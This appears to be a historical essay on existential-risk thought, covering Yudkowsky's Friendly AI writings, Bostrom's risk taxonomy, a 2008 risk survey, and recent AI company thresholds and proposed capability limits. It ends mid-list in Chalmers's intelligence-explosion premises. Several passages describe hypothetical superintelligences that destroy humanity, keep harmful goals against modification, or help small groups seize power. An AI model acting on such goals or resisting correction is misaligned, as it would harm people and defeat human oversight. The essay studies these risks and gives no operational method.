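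In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a post to the list. He had written the essay to convince readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and it offered them an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled that his interest in the Singularity began when he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read a passage about the point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

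One member of the list objected that the difference between damaged and healthy minds did not show that ability could keep rising, since it might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Singularity-worship* with his essay's definition of smartness, which included what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. The definition explained what he meant by a smarter mind, but it was not evidence that minds could become much smarter than human ones.

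His two main claims are also hard to reconcile. If people cannot comprehend superhuman minds, they have no obvious reason to trust them. Hurrying toward the singularity made sense only if greater intelligence would also bring better motives.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned the slogan into a project. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its increased intelligence to redesign itself again. This was Good's intelligence explosion, but starting from a much less capable machine. Volunteers would write the core program and share its code openly. Companies would pay for improvements because the AI would help programmers find errors, and a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would fund the parts nobody else would.

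Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he was afraid of nanotechnology. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war, and that only a superhuman mind could reliably prevent this. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He also prepared for political opposition and considered moving the project to Australia or China if American laws became too inconvenient. In these plans he treated the AI as the means of saving humanity and said little about what would happen if it had the wrong aims.

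Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It soon dropped the plan for an open project and an AI industry because he now thought a small private team might be able to build a seed AI.

### Why intelligence would not guarantee kindness

In April 2001 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians a draft about the goals such an AI should have. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), came out in June with a recommendation from Drexler. It used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that can make plans in the real world and that benefits people without harming them. Yudkowsky assumed that such a machine might quickly become far more intelligent than its designers, so they could not rely on limiting its intelligence, giving it false beliefs or restraining it by force.

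Yudkowsky considered a skeptic's example in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI exterminates humanity while turning the whole solar system into computing equipment. He replied that this story frightens people only because they can tell that the behavior is unfriendly. He suggested that if designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgments, they might not have to sacrifice anything to make it safe. But a machine could understand that people would hate the result and still produce it if its goal did not depend on what they wanted.

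He was optimistic in other ways too. He predicted that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest. He opposed regulation because he expected legislators to demand unbreakable rules, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which he thought would not work. He preferred to trust that the smartest researchers would have the most advanced projects and handle the problem best. This was largely a hope, since researchers who are good at building a machine are not necessarily careful about its effects.

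By December 2004 he had openly rejected his teenage view. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had been "so mistaken earlier in my life about the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

The main argument for his new position separates what a mind can do from what it wants to do. Yudkowsky (2006) set it out in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that appeared in a book two years later. A superintelligence could presumably make a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also have to want to make them. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they argued that an AI would cure diseases or destroy humanity because it could.

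Yudkowsky argued that people make this mistake because they predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place. This works among humans because they have much the same mental machinery. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently. Only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would have the complete trait. Natural selection can therefore build complex traits only from genes that nearly everyone already has. AI designs have no such shared ancestry, and Yudkowsky suggested that two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

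He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about a computer with sensors covering every square centimeter of the Earth. Their subjects still tended to imagine the computer with human limitations. This is good evidence that people picture machines as human without meaning to, though the experiment was about attention and location rather than motives.

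A common objection was that no goal would last, because an intelligent machine could rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky answered that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he did not currently want people to die. A machine would likewise have a reason to keep its current goal, whether that goal was to care for people or something harmful. A machine with a harmful goal might kill people without hating them, simply because it had another use for the atoms in their bodies.

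This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that superhuman machines must be kind. It does not show that they will be dangerous, because it gives no more reason to expect bad motives than good ones. To conclude that they will be dangerous, one must also believe that most goals a machine might have are incompatible with human survival, and that designers are likely to miss the few that are compatible. Yudkowsky expected designers to miss them mainly through ignorance. He feared that researchers would accumulate working programs without understanding how they worked together, and would then trust the result to be friendly.

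The leading AI systems of 2026 fit that fear quite well, since their developers cannot fully explain how they work. But Yudkowsky was wrong about which method would produce capable machines. He had compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, and neural networks succeeded. He was closer to right that people could build capable machines without understanding them.

Yudkowsky told readers to use the chapter instead of *Creating Friendly AI* as the standard introduction to the subject. He had once chosen 2010 as the year for completing a seed AI. That year, he, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

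### Bostrom's definition

While Yudkowsky was writing about one danger, Bostrom was trying to list all the ways humanity could lose its future. He gave a talk on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. He then posted a longer version on the institute's website, where he asked for comments in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. The article came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, when he was in the philosophy department at Yale.

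In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Victims can recover from or cope with an "endurable" risk, while a "terminal" one kills them or permanently ruins their chance of the sort of life they want.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
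| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The damage must be permanent, so a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom's third dimension was probability, by which he meant the best estimate people could make at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first existential risk humans created, because the people who had to decide could not rule it out.

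He argued that ordinary ways of managing risk fail for this category. Societies learned to deal with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by suffering many of them, but nobody can learn that way from extinction. A long record of survival is also less reassuring than it seems, because even if life had died out on 99 of every 100 planets like Earth, any people on the remaining one would still look back on an unbroken history.

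### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes and took their names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He called a society "posthuman" if technology had greatly enhanced its members' minds, bodies and lifespans.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | An attack with replicators, nuclear war, an engineered virus |
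| Crunch | Humans survive but never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is desirable | One uploaded mind takes over, a repressive global regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses nearly everything of value | Competition favors beings who do nothing except compete |

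Bostrom ranked eleven bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity may be living in. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered disease fifth, accidental gray goo sixth, and an asteroid or comet impact tenth. He offered the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

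He put nanotechnology first because he expected a destructive replicator to be much easier to build than a defense against it. Until that defense existed, anyone who had the technology could destroy the living world. Even if defenses came in time, countries with molecular manufacturing might have strong reasons to arm as fast as possible and to strike first. The argument depends on someone being able to build such replicators.

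Bostrom worried that the makers of a superintelligence would give it the wrong goal by mistake, for instance by treating a step toward a goal as the goal itself. In his example, which was close to the one Yudkowsky had discussed, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Bostrom also listed a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, since it might take over and carry out its faulty goals without ending intelligent life.

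Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He gave no time frame or calculation, so the figure is best read as a statement of how worried he was. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the chance were about 1 percent.

### What Bostrom borrowed and what he added

Much of Bostrom's list came from earlier writers. Drexler had already described an attack with replicators and the "active shield" that might stop one. Bostrom followed him in ranking malice above accidents and in pointing out that such a weapon would need no rare isotopes or large factories. For superintelligence, he cited Vinge's 1993 essay and books by Moravec and Kurzweil. He thanked Joy for discussions and noted that the controversy over Joy's *Wired* essay had drawn attention to some of these dangers. He did not cite Good, but he described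 a version of Good's intelligence explosion that starts from a copied human brain, in which an uploaded mind makes itself smarter and its smarter successor is then better at designing improvements.

The philosopher John Leslie had already surveyed possible causes of human extinction in *The End of the World* (1996), which Bostrom called excellent. Bostrom's main contribution was to define a category of disasters by their outcome instead of their cause. An asteroid, a virus and a badly chosen goal have little in common as technical problems, and different experts study them. Grouping them lets people compare them and ask where an extra year of work or a million dollars would help most. The category also includes disasters with survivors, which Joy's warning about extinction had mostly left out.

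The weak point of the definition is the word "potential". People can agree on whether humanity has died out, but to say that it has lost its potential, they must first agree on what it ought to become. Bostrom assumed that the answer included a posthuman society, so he counted a permanent end to technological progress as an existential disaster, even if everyone went on living comfortably. Someone content with human life as it is would not call that a disaster, and critics later objected to the definition's transhumanist roots. The disagreement matters much less for bangs, which are bad on almost any view.

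Bostrom's policy advice included a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He preferred this to the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can eliminate the risk of extinction, so the worst case is always extinction, and under that rule everyone should enjoy themselves while they can.

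He also thought that a country might have to attack another to stop it from developing unregulated assemblers, if persuasion failed. His example assumes that everyone can see how dangerous the technology is, but governments rarely have such good information. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of stockpiles of weapons that turned out not to exist.

### Which technology should come first?

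Bostrom agreed with Joy that some knowledge was dangerous, but he doubted that governments could completely ban any technology with a large commercial market. For replicators, a single violation might be fatal. He proposed instead that people try to change the order in which technologies arrive. He called this "differential technological development", which meant trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". In biology, governments would promote vaccines, sensors and protective equipment and delay work on biological weapons. In nanotechnology, they would try to have defenses in place before many countries had the means to attack. Drexler had wanted something similar for nanotechnology in 1986, but Bostrom proposed it as a general policy.

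In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky relied on only the "selective support" half of this idea, which meant choosing a technology you like and speeding it up. He argued that supporters of a ban achieve nothing until they have enough political power to pass it, whereas each person who helps a good project makes some difference. He dismissed Joy's suggestion that "we" should give up certain research. If humanity were united enough for that, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. He also argued that people handle large risks badly because they want to escape them entirely. Offered a plan with a certain 20 percent risk of extinction, they may instead choose one with a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk, even though its overall risk of extinction is about 86 percent.

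Both men wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. If it came first and worked as intended, it could help them design defenses against replicators, but developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His one exception was that nanotechnology might help people reach superintelligence by uploading human minds.

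Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and a good superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. But this assumes that developing superintelligence sooner does not make it more dangerous. If hurrying raised its risk from 10 to 25 percent, the chance of survival would fall to 75 percent, and it would be better to wait.

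Yudkowsky thought delay would not help. He argued that as computers became more powerful, building an AI would take less skill, but making one friendly would take just as much. Careless groups would therefore gain on careful ones, and eventually someone might create an AI by accident. This is a much stronger reason to study the problem early than to build an AI early, since researchers could use a delay to work out how to make it safe.

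The case for hurrying also depended on a race with nanotechnology. No assembler has appeared, so there was much more time than Yudkowsky feared when he chose 2010 as his deadline. The general policy does not depend on that mistake, but it requires predicting which inventions will protect people. Research on a virus, for example, can help people design both vaccines and weapons.

### A judge and an astronomer

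Few people outside the Extropians' circle read *Existential Risks* at first, but two well-known authors soon brought similar lists of risks to a wider public. Martin Rees, a Cambridge astrophysicist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States) in 2003. He discussed engineered diseases, runaway nanotechnology, superhuman machines, physics experiments and asteroids, and emphasized what he called "bioterror" and "bioerror". He gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. The risk of extinction alone would be lower, because civilization could collapse and leave many survivors.

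Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He thought governments neglected unlikely disasters, and he tried to include such disasters in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In one calculation, he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered low. If a particle accelerator had a one-in-ten-million chance each year of destroying the Earth, the expected cost would be $60 million a year, and its supporters would have to show that the experiments were worth that much on top of their ordinary costs.

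The probability was a guess, and even a very low price on humanity is hard to defend. The method still has an advantage over a general warning, because critics can see which number to dispute.

Neither man was a transhumanist or had a technology to promote. They could therefore reach readers who would have ignored the same warnings from an email list whose members planned to live forever.

### The Oxford survey

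In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, giving the subject a place in a philosophy department. The institute's web page *Global Catastrophic Risks* described that topic as one of four linked research programs. Sandberg joined the staff and Hanson became a research associate. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about how suddenly machine intelligence would grow. Their exchange was published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

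The institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. It opened with the launch of a book of essays that Bostrom had edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Rees wrote the foreword, and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI. The organizers handed out an informal survey that asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answer to each question.

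| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
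| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied for the highest extinction estimate. The estimate for a nanotechnology accident was a tenth of that for nanotechnology weapons, in line with Drexler's and Bostrom's view that malice was the greater danger. Nuclear war, which Bostrom had ranked second in 2002, now ranked below engineered diseases.

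Participants also seem to have thought of AI as an unusually all-or-nothing danger. They thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but only a hundredth as likely to kill everyone. For AI, their median estimates of the chance of a billion deaths and of extinction were the same. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that people cannot stop once it has gone wrong.

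The 19 percent figure became well known, but it is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered. The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and many probably knew the organizers' arguments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, described the respondents as mainly academic experts whose views did not necessarily represent those of other experts. Expertise in one risk also helps little in judging another. A specialist in epidemics has no special knowledge of molecular machines, and nobody had a track record of predicting extinctions.

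Sandberg and Bostrom may have raised the medians by leaving out blank answers, although they recognized that some people might have meant zero by a blank. If five people answer 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent, the median is 5 percent, but counting two blanks as zeros lowers it to 3 percent. They also warned of "unpacking bias", in which people give a higher total when they see a danger broken down into separate causes than when they consider it as a whole.

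The survey is better evidence of what worried this community in 2008 than of what was likely to happen. Participants also disagreed about what to do. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, and many wanted better defenses against the misuse of biology. On nanotechnology and AI, some advised governments not to fund the research at all, while others wanted crash programs so that responsible people would have the technology first.

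## Why did AI stay at the center while nanotechnology faded?

In the 2008 Oxford survey, Sandberg and Bostrom got a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and the same for superintelligent AI. Neither technology existed, so both estimates rested on theory. AI stayed at the center mainly because it has improved enormously since then, while nobody has built an assembler. But that leaves open why researchers made so little progress toward an assembler, and whether people who warn about AI today are still making the argument of the 1990s.

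### A theory that few people tested

In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join into larger structures without anyone putting them in place. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. But self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so it fails for complicated objects. If one joint in a thousand goes wrong, an object with 100 joints comes out perfect about 90 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 joints only about once in 22,000 attempts.

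The committee also considered Drexler's alternative, in which machines would position each molecule. To make large objects cheaply, such machines would have to work very fast, with almost no errors or wasted energy. Drexler had calculated that they could. The committee did not identify a mistake in his calculations, but it found that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. The best experiments, such as one in 2004 that put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal, were slow and difficult. The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of Drexler's machines "cannot be reliably predicted at this time."

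It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to recent studies of space elevators. The comparison is fair to both sides of the dispute, because the first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

The National Research Council recommended funding experiments to test the theory, but most of the money went to materials, chemistry and electronics. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, reviewed molecular manufacturing under a newer name in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). The review found that the 2015 federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but that nobody was making a focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute, which promoted the idea, took in $814,135 in 2013. Richard Jones,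 a physicist who had criticized Drexler, estimated that the field would grow significantly with about $150 million over ten years, or about 1 percent of federal nanotechnology spending over ten years at the 2015 rate.

Drexler and Jones disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler blamed disagreement over whether molecular manufacturing was possible and how to develop it, since funders would not pay for the experiments that scientists needed to settle the question. Jones thought the science was simply hard, and that ordinary research in the field already tested many of Drexler's ideas. Both explanations could be partly true. Smalley's attacks probably also made funders more reluctant. Open Philanthropy heard that academics who studied responsible innovation treated his dispute with Drexler as a warning against worrying about the distant future.

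Nick Beckstead concluded in the review that molecular manufacturing "does not yet pose a significant risk." He had worked with Drexler at Oxford and relied heavily on his views, so hostility to Drexler does not explain the conclusion. Beckstead interviewed five people and found no generally accepted proof or refutation of the idea. Like Phoenix and Drexler in 2004, he was more concerned about weapons than about gray goo, which Drexler said could only result from deliberate design. Beckstead guessed that the worst products might include new drones and cheap centrifuges for enriching uranium. Most of the people he spoke to thought that anyone watching the field closely would see the danger coming, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

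Drexler and Phoenix had told him that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade, if researchers had enough money and agreed on an approach. That decade ended in 2025 with neither condition met, so their forecast did not exactly fail, but it gives no reason to expect an assembler soon. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) found the technology still in its early stages and largely confined to specialized fields.

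AI researchers had also spent decades disappointing their funders, but they could test their ideas cheaply. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games and entered it in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the best competitor. Skeptics could check the result, and companies could use the method at once. AI has continued to pay for itself because a program that does part of a job is often worth buying, while an assembler that can make only some of its own parts has far fewer customers.

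### Where the two dangers rank now

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's Oxford institute, estimated the chance that various causes would destroy humanity's long-term potential within 100 years. His total was 1 in 6, close to the 19 percent chance of extinction in the 2008 survey, but he divided it very differently. He gave AI that does not share human values a 1 in 10 chance and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. He grouped nanotechnology with oppressive world governments, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance.

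Ord had not necessarily dismissed nanotechnology. He put the risks from nuclear war and climate change at only 1 in 1,000 each. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) pointed out that he must therefore have considered at least some of the five dangers in the shared category much more threatening than nuclear war. If all five were equal, each would be about 1 in 250. But oppressive governments could account for nearly all of the category's total risk, so the book does not establish what Ord thought about nanotechnology.

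Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA found even that margin surprisingly narrow for events that have never happened. Ord also worked with the people who had run the 2008 survey, so the similarity between the two totals is weak evidence that either total is right. The estimates are more useful as a record of how this group's concerns had shifted.

Two more recent publications support the same conclusion. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, discusses AI at length but gives molecular manufacturing one sentence, as an example of a technology that nobody has developed yet. It cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Many leading researchers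 still consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, ranks the world's most pressing problems. In March 2026 it ranked AI takeover first, people using AI to seize power second, and engineered pandemics third. Its *World problems* archive listed two articles on molecular manufacturing under "Other pressing problems". One was probably the 2022 profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which described the possible dangers as significant but less urgent because so few people were investing in the technology.

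80,000 Hours ranks problems by where one more person could do the most good, not by probability. That depends on how many people already work on a problem and whether they can solve it. In April 2025 it also decided to concentrate on AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems. Nanotechnology could therefore stay low on the list even if it became somewhat more dangerous.

One of Drexler's warnings has gained prominence as a concern about AI without nanotechnology. In 1986 he feared that a state with replicating assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its citizens. In 2025, 80,000 Hours added power grabs that use AI near the top of its list of priorities, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). It worries that surveillance and other tools of control could let a small group entrench its rule. Assemblers would make such a government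 stronger, but it could probably do without them if AI and robots replaced enough officials, soldiers and workers.

AI could also make nanotechnology a concern again. Drexler expected automated engineers to design molecular machines, and superhuman AI researchers might settle whether such machines can work. Someone who expects these researchers within a few years has little reason to treat nanotechnology as a separate, slower danger, but also can't use its slow progress so far as grounds to rule it out.

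### Did the AI argument change, or only its name?

In his 2007 post dividing the singularity into three claims, published by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing the claims into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, held by people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article on the subject. They had picked up none of the three claims, only an impression that some nerds were waiting for something huge and unspecified, and they called it a religion for geeks.

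His own organization was still called the Singularity Institute. It changed its name in January 2013, mostly for a practical reason. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference a month earlier, and the two organizations wanted to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). When the institute then did market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, so it chose a general one. The institute said the new name suited its shift toward technical research, and that its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

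The following year, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations." He kept the more precise terms "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", and quoted Good's 1965 definition in full, including its condition that the machine be docile.

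Bostrom also put little weight on the pattern of accelerating economic growth, which Kurzweil would have treated as strong evidence. He described Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. Bostrom thought there were better reasons to take superintelligence seriously. In the 1998 debate with Vinge, he had already rejected the claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity.

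Without nanotechnology, the case for AI risk rested mostly on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's argument that a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The argument changed mostly before the vocabulary did. By 2004, Yudkowsky had rejected his early belief that superintelligences would be kind, nine years before his institute dropped "Singularity" from its name.

The new words probably made the argument easier to accept. In 2023 many leading technologists, including the heads of the largest AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and mentions neither the singularity nor nanotechnology. But the signatures are better evidence of how respectable the worry had become than of how likely extinction is. The worry became respectable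 at least as much because of what AI systems could do by then as because of the words their critics chose.

### Where convergence survives

US officials had expected nanotechnology to bring the other fields together. Today AI has that role, and people worry most about its combination with biology. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists this combination as one of three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe, along with AI in warfare and a loss of control over AI itself. AI might advance the life sciences faster than people can understand or regulate the results. Progress in biology was already reducing the money, equipment and expertise that a dangerous project requires. This concern is close to Joy's fear of knowledge that small groups could use, and AI companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 in response to it.

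Faster research also helps people design vaccines and detect outbreaks. Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones applies directly here. But 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends only $1 billion to $2 billion a year on preventing engineered pandemics, about a five-hundredth of what it spends on climate change.

Experts disagree widely about whether such a pandemic could kill everyone. Critics have argued that Ord's figure of 1 in 30 is too high, and in 2017 the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is most plausible if one or more diseases strike in combination with other disasters. Even a pandemic that killed far fewer people would justify much better defenses.

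The nearest modern equivalent to gray goo is "mirror bacteria". In *Science* in December 2024, thirty-eight scientists asked their colleagues not to create them. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. The scientists argued that the predators of ordinary bacteria probably couldn't eat them, and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize them. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause deadly infections, a risk they called "of unprecedented scope and scale."

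Drexler had imagined artificial "bacteria" that would out-compete real ones, but chemists could doubt whether his machines were possible. Mirror bacteria are more plausible, because ordinary bacteria already copy themselves. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. It is also uncertain how well one would survive outdoors. The scientists' argument for stopping early is still strong, because if a test proved them right, the harm could be irreversible.

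The scientists asked for a much narrower relinquishment than Joy did. They wanted people to give up one kind of organism before any company depended on selling it. They did not ask people to give up biotechnology, or even research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had worked toward a mirror cell herself and stopped. These conditions are unusually favorable for voluntary restraint, and almost none of them apply to AI developers.

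### The singularity in a company blog

The AI industry revived the word "singularity." Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He reported that some scientists were already two or three times as productive as before, and he expected AI to help researchers build better AI. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different.

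Altman called the existing process "a larval version of recursive self-improvement." As Fortune (2025) explained, he did not mean that AI had started to improve itself without human help. In Good's argument, machines become better designers than people and no longer need them, whereas in Altman's version people were still doing the research with better tools, as they had with earlier computers. Whether this process becomes the one Good described depends on how much of the research AI can take over.

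Yudkowsky might have called Altman's post another example of singularity paste. Yudkowsky used "event horizon" for Vinge's claim that people cannot see past the arrival of superhuman minds, but Altman said that people had already passed the event horizon and found life less strange than expected. Altman also predicted that wonders would become routine. If the change is that gentle, it is accelerating change and not the break in history that Vinge described. In July 2026, comments by Altman and Elon Musk brought the word "singularity" back to public attention, and Fortune (2026) noted that people had once associated it mostly with science fiction.

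### From relinquishment to limits

Good's idea has also entered company policy. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which the company must treat as met if it observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on observations of current models, although METR had estimated five days earlier that progress was already faster.

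It makes sense to act on expectations here, because a company that waited for proof of a runaway might understand its machine too late, which is the danger Wiener had warned about. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation, and Anthropic decides for itself when it has met its threshold. It also made the announcement nine days before its stock market debut, and investors could read it as a warning or as a reason to buy shares.

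Other companies are not bound by Anthropic's threshold. On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the companies would revise the limits over time. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

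Joy wanted people to stop pursuing certain knowledge. Altman and Brockman want companies to continue research up to a limit and pass it once they have good enough safeguards. Their proposal is therefore closer to Bostrom's idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive. It would amount to relinquishment only if nobody could ever show that the next step was safe. Joy also had to worry about every small laboratory, which was one of his hardest problems. Training the most advanced AI models requires huge data centers, so an agreement among a few companies could cover most of that work for now.

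A limit also needs a measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower number, and perfect predictions would give 1. Perplexity is precise and takes little computation, so companies could agree on it more easily than on a definition of intelligence.

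Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at using a computer or solving a problem without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

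This is a serious objection to perplexity as the only measure, but not to limits in general, since companies could also test what their models can do. The larger difficulty is the competition that Vinge described in 1993. An agreement would need inspections that could detect cheating, and it would have to include companies in other countries. It would also need someone other than the companies to decide which safeguards are adequate.

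## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold up?

The case for limiting AI research rests partly on Good's claim that machines designing better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Whether this would happen depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which researchers have recently begun to measure. They have found that AI is speeding up AI research, but they have not yet found a process that could keep accelerating without more people and computers.

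### The argument in steps

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a series of premises, so that critics could say which one they rejected. In slightly simplified form:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than any human.
2. A more intelligent machine is a better designer, so this one will be able to design a machine more intelligent than itself.
3. The same will be true of its successor, and of many generations after that.
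4. Nothing will stop the machines from doing what they are able to do.
5. Machines far more intelligent than people will therefore follow.

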